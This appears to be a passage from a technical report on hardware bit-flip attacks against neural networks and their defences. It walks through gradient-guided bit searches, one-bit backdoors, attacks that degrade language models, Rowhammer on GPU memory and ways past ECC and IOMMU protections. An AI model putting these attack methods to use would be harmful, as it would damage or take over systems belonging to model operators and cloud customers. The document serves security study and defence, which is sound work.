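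A neuron usually adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so one wrong term of ordinary size tends to change the total very little. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared floating-point and 8-bit weights by simulating bit flips in ResNet-18, an image classifier. In the floating-point version, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight made the network useless. In the 8-bit version, 100 random flips lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point.

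Quantisation therefore protects well against random errors. But a few of the many millions of possible bit flips may do far more harm than the average one, and several of them may reinforce each other.

### Searching for the worst flips

Write *B* for the bits that hold a model's weights, *B*′ for the same bits after the attack, and *D*(*B*, *B*′) for the number of places where they differ. With at most *k* flips, the attacker wants to

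maximise *L*(*f*(*x*; *B*′), *t*) subject to *D*(*B*, *B*′) ≤ *k*

Here *x* is a small sample of inputs. In the version that Rakin and colleagues used, *t* is the undamaged model's own outputs for those inputs, so the attacker doesn't need correct labels. Trying every combination of bits is infeasible because there are nearly 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits from the 93.5 million in an 8-bit ResNet-18.

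The method that Rakin and colleagues proposed, progressive bit search, finds a good set of flips one at a time. It starts with the gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if a bit changed. For bit *i* of a weight *w* with scale *c*,

∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ = (∂*L*/∂*w*) × *c* × 2^*i*

except that the sign bit has −2^7 in place of 2^*i*. High-order bits of influential weights therefore rank highest. A bit is a useful candidate if it is 0 and the gradient is positive, or 1 and the gradient is negative, since flipping it should then raise the loss.

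The gradient only estimates the effect of a flip, because a flip changes a weight in one jump rather than by a tiny amount. The search therefore takes the best candidate bit from each layer, flips it, measures the loss and restores the bit. It keeps the flip that did the most damage and repeats the process on the damaged network. Each flip is chosen with the earlier ones in place, so the errors build on each other.

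Thirteen flips reduced the 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1 percent, the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 took 11 flips and AlexNet took 17. On CIFAR-10, most runs took fewer than 20, and storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 made no clear difference. Rakin and colleagues made the flips in software, on image classifiers that are small by today's standards, and assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. They showed that the worst case is much worse than the average one, but we cannot infer from their counts how many flips an attack on a current model would take.

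Errors caused by flipped bits often grew as they passed through the network. Flipping 20 bits in the first layer of VGG-16 cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10 percent, while flipping 20 in the last layer left it at 85 percent. Training the network with flipped bits, a defense modeled on adversarial training, did not help because the search could always find other vulnerable bits.

In a sparse model, most weights are zero, so an accelerator can save memory by storing only the nonzero weights, each with a number giving its position. An attacker can try flipping bits in these position numbers and keep the most damaging flips, just as with the weights. If a weight belongs to input 6 (0110 in binary), for example, flipping the top bit of its position moves it to input 14 (1110). The weight keeps its value but multiplies input 14 instead of input 6. A defence that checks only for weights of unusual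 size would miss these flips.

An attacker can flip only some of the bits in real memory. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), only about 0.05 percent of cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer, and they are in different places on every device. The search in *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore checks each candidate bit against a map of which bits Rowhammer can flip in the attacker's memory, and in which direction, and skips those without a match. Rowhammer also flips bits that the attacker did not choose. These extra flips hardly matter to someone who wants to wreck the model, but they can spoil an attack that depends on the model appearing normal.

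### Failure, chosen errors and backdoors

Progressive bit search aims at general failure. A model that guesses at random is useless, but its owner will probably notice soon and reload a clean copy. An attacker may prefer to cause chosen errors, such as misclassifying one person's photograph, while the rest of the answers stay correct. The search then has to balance two goals:

minimise *L*(*f*(*x*ₐ; *B*′), *y*ₐ) + *λ* *L*(*f*(*x*; *B*′), *t*) subject to *D*(*B*, *B*′) ≤ *k*

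The first term rewards the wrong answer *y*ₐ on the chosen inputs *x*ₐ. The second penalises changes to other answers, and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding them.

A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker can use it later on any input by adding a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker can design the trigger and the flips together. *TBT* (2019) introduced this idea for models already in use. According to *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), TBT selects influential neurons in the last layer, builds a trigger that activates them strongly, and then looks for bits to flip.

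Yan and colleagues reran published attacks of each kind on five image classifiers, so their results give a rough comparison.

| Aim | Flips | Result without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| General failure | 10–30 | Accuracy of 0.1–20% |
| Misclassify one class (T-BFA) | 3–20 | Over 99% success |
| Misclassify one image (TA-LBF) | 9–19 on average | 100% success |
| Backdoor (TBT) | 97–147 | 77–100% success |

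Early backdoors needed many more flips than the other attacks. Hitting a hundred exact bits with Rowhammer is very difficult, so later researchers tried to reduce the number or choose flips that were possible in real memory. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, accounted for the hardware's restrictions when searching for bits to flip, then used Rowhammer to insert a backdoor. They describe it as the first such attack carried out from start to finish on real hardware.

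Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips needed to insert a trojan into a full-precision model to one. Floating-point arithmetic helps explain why one can be enough. Suppose a weight of 0.0625 connects a neuron to the score for one class. In FP16 its exponent bits are 01011, and flipping the middle one gives 01111, which raises the weight to 1. If the neuron's output is normally about 0.5, the flip adds less than 0.5 to the class's score, and most answers stay the same. But if a trigger drives the output to 20, the flip adds almost 19. Flipping the top exponent bit would raise the weight too much, because the class would then win on nearly every input that activated the neuron.

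Li and colleagues tested several architectures, including a vision transformer, on four image datasets. On average, the backdoor worked 99.6 percent of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 0.06 percent. They demonstrated the physical flip on 16 gigabytes of Samsung DDR3, according to CISO2CISO, a security website. DDR3 is an old type of main memory, so the demonstration did not test a GPU's own memory. They also found that the attack withstood existing defences against backdoors. Inspecting the training data or the model file before deployment cannot reveal the backdoor, because both are clean until the bit flips.

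The one-bit result does not cover every model. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a single flip as enough for some models, and *ROBBIN* notes that the search does not account for other bits that Rowhammer may flip at the same time. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduced SOLEFLIP, a one-bit backdoor for quantised models, so avoiding floating-point weights is not a complete defence.

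### Bit flips in language models

Even large language models are vulnerable to chosen bit flips. AttentionBreaker, a 2024 attack, combines gradients with the size of the weights to find sign bits that, when flipped, make the model produce gibberish. SilentStriker, from 2025, is designed to make the answers wrong while keeping the text fluent. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both attacks and applied the flips in software to 8-bit models. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 percent, and fluency with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

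| Model | Attack | MMLU, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AttentionBreaker, 10 flips | 71.0% → 27.0% | 10.89 → 64,978 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SilentStriker, 160 flips | 70.0% → 37.0% | 10.89 → 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AttentionBreaker, 500 flips | 79.2% → 25.0% | 7.74 → 31,047 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SilentStriker | 78.5% → 76.0% | 7.74 → 8.05 |

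Flipping ten of its roughly 64 billion bits was enough to ruin the Llama model, but a user would see the problem in the first sentence. The SilentStriker attack is more worrying in practice, because the model still writes normally while losing most of its advantage over guessing. An operator who monitors only for crashes and garbled text might leave it running. But the attack was much weaker on Qwen2.5-7B, so the same method can't do this much damage to every model without garbling its text.

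Attackers can also target values other than the quantised weights in these models. SBFA, a 2025 search that also requires full knowledge of the model, looks through the small groups of values that an 8-bit language model keeps in floating point, as Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues note in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026). They also showed that an attacker who targets such values does not need to know the model's weights.

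### How much the attacker must know

To calculate gradients for progressive bit search, an attacker needs the model's architecture, its exact weights and some suitable inputs. A public model provides the first two, but if the victim has fine-tuned it privately, a list of bits calculated from the public version may no longer work. Researchers have gradually reduced how much an attacker needs to know. For example, *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, studied how to insert backdoors with only partial knowledge of the model.

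CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, requires knowledge of a model's architecture but not its weights, gradients or any data. It relies on "8-bit" models storing some values in other formats. Image classifiers often store their biases, the constants added to each neuron's sum, as 32-bit integers. Language models often keep the weights of their normalisation layers, which hold intermediate values within a steady range, in floating point. These exceptions take up little memory because there are so few of them. In the four language models tested, the quantised weights held over 99.96 percent of the bits.

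Flipping one bit in a 32-bit bias can change it by more than a billion quantisation steps, while flipping one in an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128. Each step is smaller for a bias, but the flip can still change the bias by a much larger amount. In ResNet-18, one random flip among the high-precision values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among the quantised weights did not lower it.

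The attacker can therefore choose a group of values and accept a flip almost anywhere in it. Abumandour and colleagues first tested this on six image classifiers and four language models, assuming that every selected bit would flip. They reduced each model to guessing in 81.5 to 100 percent of runs, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. Spreading up to 64 flips at random over all the parameters reduced the language models to guessing in no more than 12.5 percent of runs.

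Accepting any bit matters even more when vulnerable cells are rare. Suppose the attacker searches *m* pages of memory, and each cell is vulnerable with probability *p*. The chance of finding a page that can flip one exact bit is about *mp*. For *r* exact bits on separate pages, it is about

(*mp*/*r*)^*r*

If only 0.01 bits per million are vulnerable, an attacker searching the 262,144 pages in one gibibyte has a 0.26 percent chance of being able to flip one exact bit. For 28 exact bits, the chance is about 2 × 10^−113. The chance of being able to flip at least one bit anywhere in the high-precision values was at least 94.8 percent for all six image classifiers. In simulations at this level of vulnerability, CoarseHammer reduced models' accuracy to the level of guessing in up to 84 percent of runs, while three earlier attacks, including progressive bit search and DeepHammer, never succeeded.

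The researchers also produced the flips physically, using Rowhammer on a server with ordinary DDR4 memory. The median accuracy of all ten models fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. ResNet-50 fell from 96.1 to 13.4 percent on CIFAR-10, and the language models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, fell to 25 percent on MMLU. Each attack took 24 to 32 seconds once the attacker had mapped the weak cells. The same targets still work after fine-tuning, because it leaves the number formats and layer sizes unchanged.

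CoarseHammer is strong evidence that keeping weights secret will not prevent general failure. It is weaker evidence about accelerators, because the bit flips were in a server's main memory, and this attack could not reach a chip's high-precision values if they were kept on the processor. The attacker also had to run a program on the same machine and influence which physical memory the victim received. Because CoarseHammer works without precise control, it causes general failure rather than errors the attacker chooses or a backdoor.

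Some attackers can target the code that runs a model instead of the model itself. FrameFlip changes an instruction in a mathematics library that many models share, making the processor take the wrong branch. To see how common such weak points are, Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional branches in one library. Only 85 reversals reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. Checks on the model's weights would not find these changes because they affect code on the host.

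### Checksums and decoys

The most direct defence is to check whether the weights have changed. The system stores a checksum, which is a short number calculated from a block of data, and later recalculates it to see if it still matches. RADAR keeps a two-bit checksum for each group of weights, and HASHTAG keeps a longer fingerprint of the layers most vulnerable to attack. If the checksum is a plain sum, two flips in opposite directions can cancel out and go undetected. Shorter checksums save memory but make it more likely that a damaged group will match by chance.

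Designers often save more effort by checking only the bits that a gradient search would choose. Abumandour and colleagues argue that this leaves models undefended against their attack, CoarseHammer, because many such schemes don't cover biases and normalisation weights. They did not test CoarseHammer against RADAR or HASHTAG, but the gap follows from which parameters the checks cover.

NeuroPots adds decoy neurons that a bit search is likely to target. It guards them with checksums and keeps a clean copy of their weights in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. According to figures that Yan and colleagues collected for ResNet-20, this stopped 93.3 percent of the attack, increased running time by 9.7 percent and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The decoys work only on an attacker who follows the gradient, because one who picks targets by number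 format has no reason to touch them.

### Watching how the model behaves

A system can also monitor the results of the computation instead of the weights. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes counters inside the accelerator that record statistics for each layer, such as the share of intermediate values near zero. A small classifier compares these statistics with a profile of the undamaged model. If the classifier detects an attack, the system finds the layers that changed most and resets any extreme weights in each one to that layer's average.

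The detector's accuracy depended on which bit was flipped. For 32-bit floating-point weights, it was right 95 to 98 percent of the time for exponent flips, 90 to 93 percent for sign flips, and 70 to 75 percent for flips in the fraction. The lower accuracy for fraction flips matters less because they usually do little harm. Results for language models ranged from 74 to 95 percent. When the attacker knew which statistics the system monitored and chose flips to disturb them as little as possible, the detection rate in two image classifiers was still at least 93.8 percent. That test assumed that the attacker could not alter the counters, which are on the chip and not in DRAM.

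False alarms may be a bigger problem. In the tests with one to eight random flips, the false-alarm rate was between 2.9 and 4.2 percent. At 3 percent, a service that received a million requests a day and judged each one separately would get about 30,000 false alarms a day, even with no attack. An operator would have to combine evidence from many requests, which would delay the response.

Repair worked well for image classifiers but did little for language models. Fifteen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, and resetting weights to the average brought it back to 67.4 percent. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 67.3 to 22 percent after 100 flips and recovered only to 27 percent. Replacing an extreme weight with the average limits the damage but does not restore the original value, and the remaining errors build up over many layers. For language models, BARE-AI is more useful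 for alerting the operator to reload the weights.

The researchers estimate that the monitors would add less than 3 percent to energy use, less than 4 percent to chip area and about 10 percent to response time. They tested detection by imitating the counters in software and took the energy and area figures from circuit-design tools, so nobody has yet measured the complete system on a chip.

### Moving the target

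ObfusBFA makes it harder to hit a chosen bit by changing where the weights are stored in memory. Each time the model loads, ObfusBFA inserts a random number of extra layers and neurons that do not affect the model's output. An extra layer might multiply its input by the identity matrix, which returns the same values, and an extra neuron has weights of zero. These additions shift the real weights to new places, so the attacker's precise flips become nearly random.

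In tests by Yan and colleagues, ResNet-50 with the defence kept its normal 75.8 percent accuracy after 10 bit flips that would otherwise have reduced it to 0.1 percent. Among the targeted attacks, the defence did worst against the one-class attack on ResNet-32, but still cut its success rate from 99.7 to 21.4 percent. No TBT backdoor worked more than 8.2 percent of the time. The defence added 6.6 percent to the running time of ResNet-20.

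Yan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method but not the random choices, and who flips many bits around each original target. Targeted attacks succeeded at most 22.9 percent of the time. General attacks were somewhat more effective, lowering ResNet-20's accuracy from 85.4 to 76.1 percent in the worst case. An attacker who can discover the new layout is more dangerous, so the researchers suggest generating a fresh one about every ten minutes.

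The approach relies on random flips being harmless, which is true for quantised weights but not for the high-precision values beside them. Abumandour and colleagues therefore expect CoarseHammer to defeat it, but they did not test this, and the extra layers might disturb the profiling they use to locate those values.

### Encoding the weights so that they can be repaired

Storing each weight as a single bit limits the damage that one flip can do. Abumandour and colleagues cite an earlier result in which this raised the average number of flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. But Yan and colleagues' comparison shows that a defence against general failure may be useless against attacks with other aims. With one version of single-bit weights, ResNet-32 lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the TBT backdoor still succeeded 94.8 percent of the time.

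SANAI instead uses an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds parity bits calculated from the data so that the system can find and reverse a limited number of bit flips. Ordinary ECC needs extra memory for the parity bits, but SANAI stores them in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes barely affect accuracy. It protects only the top few bits of weights in the most sensitive layers. A secret key determines how to read the parity bits and which weights the code groups together.

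The grouping is essential because a bit search tends to choose weights close to each other. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 chosen bits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using a version of SANAI that could correct four errors in each group. When neighbouring weights shared a group, 22 groups had more errors than the code could correct, and accuracy fell to 10.1 percent. When the key scattered the weights, the same flips put no more than three errors in any group, and accuracy was 94.9 percent.

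For language models, the researchers used a stronger code that corrects up to 12 errors in a group of 12 weights. An attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most one error per weight, so the code can correct every error in a group. In the largest test, over 1.17 million flips in the protected layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct left no damage after correction.

An attacker who knows this can flip a second bit in some of the weights to cause a thirteenth error. When the grouping was public, an attacker needed about 600 errors to damage a half-billion-weight model as much as 26 flips did without protection. When the key was secret, the code repaired every attack tried, up to 1,300 errors. An attacker who obtained the key could damage the model again, though less efficiently, so the protection depends heavily on storing the key where the attacker cannot read it.

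SANAI also has limits that a key would not remove. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet stayed at 1.5 percent accuracy after 500 flips, even though the code corrected every protected group, because 90 percent of the weights were unprotected. The main results assume that the layers holding the parity are undamaged, and 4-bit models have too little spare room for the parity. Rahaman and colleagues simulated all the flips. They also designed a circuit that would check weights on their way into the accelerator and add an estimated 0.41 percent to the accelerator's area. The circuit can detect any single flip but relies on software to repair it.

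SANAI encodes quantised weights, so biases and normalisation weights would need separate protection. In the language models that Abumandour and colleagues attacked, those values and everything else outside the quantised weights made up less than 0.04 percent of the bits. Keeping two spare copies and taking a majority vote would therefore add less than 0.08 percent to the model's memory. The copies would have to be far enough apart that one burst of flips could not damage the same value in two of them.

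## Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Until 2025, researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer attacks only on the memory that serves a CPU. *GPUHammer* then flipped eight bits in a graphics card's memory and showed that a single flip could ruin an image classifier. A year later, attacks of the same kind could take control of a computer in about a minute, and one had overcome the error correction that NVIDIA recommended as a defence. Researchers demonstrated these attacks on a few models of workstation and desktop card, and they know much less about the chips used in AI datacentres.

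### How activating a row disturbs its neighbours

A DRAM chip is divided into banks, each a grid of cells with tens of thousands of rows. To read any cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, which copies the row's contents into a buffer. Each activation also makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. One activation does no harm, because the next refresh restores the lost charge. But if a program activates the same row thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to read as the opposite value. The next refresh makes the error persist, since it restores whatever value the cell now appears to hold.

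Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which addresses each one may use. Rowhammer bypasses this control because the attacker's program changes a row without writing to it, and rows belonging to different programs can be next to each other on the chip.

As manufacturers have made memory cells smaller, it has taken fewer activations to flip a bit. According to *GPUHammer*, the minimum fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones. The weakest cell the researchers found in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card, needed about 12,300 activations.

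### Why target row refresh misses some attacks

Memory manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip tracks which rows it activates unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before they lose too much charge. A complete record would need a counter for every row, so many chips only track a few rows at a time or sample activations at certain moments.

An attacker can exploit either shortcut. The attacker can activate many decoy rows along with the row beside the weak cell, so that the decoys fill the tracker and the extra refreshes go to rows that were never at risk. The attacker can also activate the row beside the weak cell only when the chip isn't sampling.

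Manufacturers do not publish how their trackers work, so researchers infer it from which attacks succeed. On the A6000, *GPUHammer* produced no flips with patterns of 16 rows or fewer and consistent flips with 17 or more, which suggests that the tracker holds 16 rows per bank.

Decoys take time away from the row that matters. If a bank can manage *N* activations between refreshes, and the attack shares them equally among *n* rows, each row gets *N*/*n*. On the A6000, *N* was about 393,000, so with 24 rows each one got

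393,000/24 ≈ 16,400

This is only a little above the 12,300 activations the weakest cell needed, so most cells were safe. Attacks improved greatly once researchers found ways to use fewer activations on decoys.

### Why GPUs seemed harder to attack

Rowhammer attacks on neural networks first targeted main memory, which holds the weights when a model runs on a CPU. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan used Rowhammer to flip a chain of chosen bits in a model's weights. But most large models run on GPUs, and several features of GPU memory made Rowhammer attacks harder.

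An attacker needs to know which addresses lie in the same bank and which rows are close together. NVIDIA keeps this layout secret, and its GPUs do not reveal physical addresses even to privileged software. *GPUHammer* recovered enough of the layout by timing memory reads. Reading two rows of the same bank in turn takes longer than reading from two different banks, because the bank must close one row before opening the other.

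Speed was another obstacle. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 for a CPU, and GPU memory also refreshes more often. A direct translation of a CPU attack made only about 100,000 row activations in 32 milliseconds, or fewer than 7,000 for each of 16 rows, which was too few to flip any bits on the A6000. Because a GPU can run thousands of threads at once, the researchers could overlap the threads' reads. This raised the rate almost sevenfold, close to the memory's limit.

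### Eight flips and five ruined classifiers

Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto tested GPUHammer on an A6000 with error correction switched off. They searched four of the card's 384 banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip, with at least one in each bank searched.

Their attack assumes that two customers share the GPU by taking turns, each running for a fraction of a second, while the data of both can stay in memory. The attacker first looks for weak cells in their own share of the memory. They then free the piece that contains one, wait for the victim's model to be loaded there, and hammer a nearby row that they still hold. The researchers relied on a memory manager, common in machine learning, that immediately reallocates freed memory. They left other memory managers for later work.

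The researchers attacked five image classifiers with FP16 weights and tested them on ImageNet. For each bit flip, they made 50 attempts, shifting the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. The table shows two of the four flips they tried.

| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
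| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG-16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The exponent flip lowered the models' accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points because it multiplied one small weight by 65,536. Another of the four flips changed the same exponent bit and did similar damage, while the fourth changed a bit in the fraction and had almost no effect.

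Reporting the worst of 50 attempts makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would be, but the attacker didn't need many. On average, the models had lost a fifth of their accuracy after two attempts and more than 99 percent of it after eight. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per model.

The attacker could not choose which weight to damage, so the attack could only make a model fail in general. Its effect also depended on the number format. None of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the attack did limited damage to models in that format. The researchers did not test 8-bit integer weights, which tolerate random flips much better.

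### From a damaged model to control of the computer

GPU memory holds page tables as well as model weights. These tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. They also keep programs out of each other's memory, because a program can reach only the locations that its own tables list.

A single bit flip in a page table can break this separation. If the flip makes an entry point to another of the attacker's page tables instead of to ordinary data, the attacker can edit that table like any other data and add entries for any location in the GPU's memory. They can then read and write any of that memory without using Rowhammer again.

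Three teams presented versions of this attack at the same session of a security conference in 2026. In the first, *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues found many more weak cells than GPUHammer had. They hammered the rows on both sides of a weak cell, which cut the activations needed from about 13,000 to 8,500, and timed the activations to avoid the tracker's sampling. They also attacked six banks at once.

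They then tested 17 A6000 cards and produced bit flips on 16, so the Toronto card was not unusual in being vulnerable. The 16 cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte, compared with 44 using GPUHammer's method. Individual cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte.

Only about 9 percent of the flips were in a suitable place for the page-table attack, so at the average rate of 4.65 flips an hour, an attacker would find a usable one about every 2.3 hours. The rest of the attack took Hu and colleagues an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials.

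The attack eventually gave access to the host computer's memory as well as the GPU's. A GPU can exchange data directly with the host over PCIe, and each page-table entry records whether it refers to GPU memory or host memory. By changing that record, the attacker can make the GPU read or overwrite the host's memory, including the data the operating system uses to decide who is an administrator.

Wan, Guo and colleagues describe the second version in *GeForge*. They found over 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. They aimed the flip at a higher level of the translation tables, so that an entry there led the GPU to a fake page table written by the attacker. This also gave them administrator rights on the host.

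Both attacks on the host fail if the computer's IOMMU is on. An IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach. However, it is off by default in computers' start-up settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the third version of the attack, took over the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to leave some memory open so that the GPU can exchange messages with its driver, the host software that manages it. In dozens of places, the driver used values from those messages without checking them. By writing a false length into one message, the researchers made the driver copy data past the end of its buffer and into a protected part of the operating system. From there they gained administrator rights. An IOMMU cannot prevent this, because the GPU writes only to memory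 it has permission to use.

An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can do more to a model than flip bits in its weights, even without attacking the host. Lin and colleagues showed that they could use a fault attack to steal a language model's weights while it served users.

They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. This reduced the accuracy of all five image classifiers they tested from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, while running times changed by less than 7 percent. FrameFlip similarly altered library code on the host, but this attack altered the GPU's copy, which users normally cannot inspect.

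These attacks assumed that error correction was off. The Toronto researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default.

### What error correction can catch

Many GPUs offer ECC that can correct one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. Its extra bits ensure that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. Suppose 00000000 and 00001111 are both valid patterns in a small code of this kind, and the memory should hold 00000000.

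| Flips | Pattern read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000001 | The ECC restores 00000000, the only valid pattern one flip away |
| 2 | 00000011 | The ECC reports an error but cannot repair it, because two valid patterns are equally close |
| 3 | 00000111 | The ECC "corrects" the data to 00001111, which is wrong |

Three bit flips can leave the stored bits closer to a wrong codeword than to the correct one. The ECC then adds a fourth error and records the result as a successful correction.

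NVIDIA does not publish the details of its error-correcting code (ECC). Lin and colleagues inferred from errors they caused on an A6000 that the code protects each group of 16 bytes separately. An attacker therefore needs at least two bit flips in the same 16 bytes to cause an error that the ECC cannot repair.

That was very unlikely when attacks produced only a few flips, but the chance rises steeply with their number. If flips fall at random, with an average of *λ* in each group, the share of groups with exactly two is about

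*λ*²/2

and the share with exactly three is about *λ*³/6. Ten times as many flips therefore produce about 100 times as many doubles and 1,000 times as many triples. A gigabyte contains about 67 million groups. GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte would produce roughly two doubles in every million gigabytes.

### How GPUThor got past it

GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026, produces thousands of times more bit flips than GPUHammer. It activates the rows meant to cause flips much more often than the decoys, instead of activating them all equally. Attackers already did this with CPU memory, but a GPU tends to merge repeated reads of the same row into one activation, which the researchers found a way to prevent. They also found that the chip issues its extra refreshes much less often than earlier work had assumed, so the decoys have to mislead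 the tracker less often.

The attack could activate a row up to 110,000 times between refreshes, about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer. This flipped cells that had withstood 16,400 activations.

The table shows results from four banks on each of four workstation cards, all with ECC off. The times cover the whole attack on the page tables, including the search for a usable flip.

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Attack time, GPUHammer | Attack time, GPUThor |
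|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

The A5000's rate is not far below the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that Lin and colleagues cite for one of the strongest attacks on DDR4.

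Across the four cards, the researchers found 387 groups of 16 bytes with two flips and two groups with three. Groups with two flips were about as common as chance would predict. For the half gigabyte tested on the A6000, the formula above predicts 49, and the researchers found 53. Defeating the ECC therefore required a very large number of flips, but no special skill in placing them together.

These counts show the errors ECC would have had to handle, but the researchers could enable it only on the A6000 because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards did not allow it. The paper's evidence that the attack gains full control with ECC enabled therefore covers only the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported this result for all four cards.

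On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the ECC detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. Recovery in the cloud can take about 20 minutes, so a sustained attack could keep the GPU out of action more than a fifth of the time. The card also replaces a faulty row with a spare after each such error, but it has only eight spares per bank. Within 18 hours, it had used up the spares in one bank and flagged itself as eligible for return to the manufacturer.

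A crash would normally stop an attacker, but the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting an error, and programs could still use the corrupted data during that time. That was long enough to take over the host through a damaged page table if the IOMMU was off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places suitable for this attack.

The researchers also caused one triple bit flip that the ECC wrongly "corrected" without stopping anything. Because no crash would cut the attack short, they could use the GPUBreach method to gain administrator rights even with the IOMMU on. This result, the most serious in the paper, rests on a single error found in four of the card's 384 banks. It proves that ECC and an IOMMU together do not guarantee safety, but gives little indication of how long an attacker would have to search on another card.

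ECC still made the attack much slower. Finding suitable bit flips without setting off the detector took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole process took 1.1 minutes.

### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of following it

In July 2025, after GPUHammer, NVIDIA published a security notice that recommended enabling ECC. It published another on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper appeared. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, a digest of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, NVIDIA still recommends ECC and also advises owners to turn on the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs.

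The new advice is sensible, but each measure has gaps. GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on, but only if ECC is off or the attacker has got past it. A jump in corrected errors is a good warning sign, because an attack like GPUThor causes many single-bit flips for every double-bit flip. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. Ordinary users can also read the counter, which helps attackers find weak cells.

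ECC reduces usable memory and slows these cards, which is why many owners leave it off. The extra bits take up 6.25 percent of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. *GPUHammer* reports that switching ECC on reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12 percent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. These losses are modest for a machine that runs other people's programs, but hard to justify on one that runs only its owner's.

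### How practical the attacks are

Some security specialists doubt that GPUThor matters much in practice. Enoch Root, writing for the security company Kaspersky in September 2026, called the attack "partially effective" and the general approach "largely theoretical".

These attacks require an attacker who can already run programs on the GPU. They work on particular cards, and the attacker must find the weak cells on each one. The GPUThor attack with ECC on also assumed a machine with a single customer, where the layout of memory is predictable. For its takeover of the host, GPUBreach assumed that the attacker had already learned where the operating system keeps certain data, which would take a separate attack. An intruder who can run programs on a workstation may find an ordinary software flaw easier to exploit.

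The researchers gained administrator rights on real machines, and with ECC off they did so quickly, so calling the attacks "largely theoretical" goes too far. People who share a GDDR6 card with strangers or run untrusted programs on one are most at risk. A cloud provider that rents such cards to several customers at once, with ECC off, meets almost all the conditions for an attack.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a shared GPU's memory so that no two customers use the same bank. *GPUHammer* reports that this should prevent one customer from corrupting another's weights. Whether it would also stop the page-table attack is unknown.

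### Datacentre chips and newer generations

None of the studies described here produced bit flips in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the usual memory in AI datacentres. The table shows which NVIDIA cards the researchers tested.

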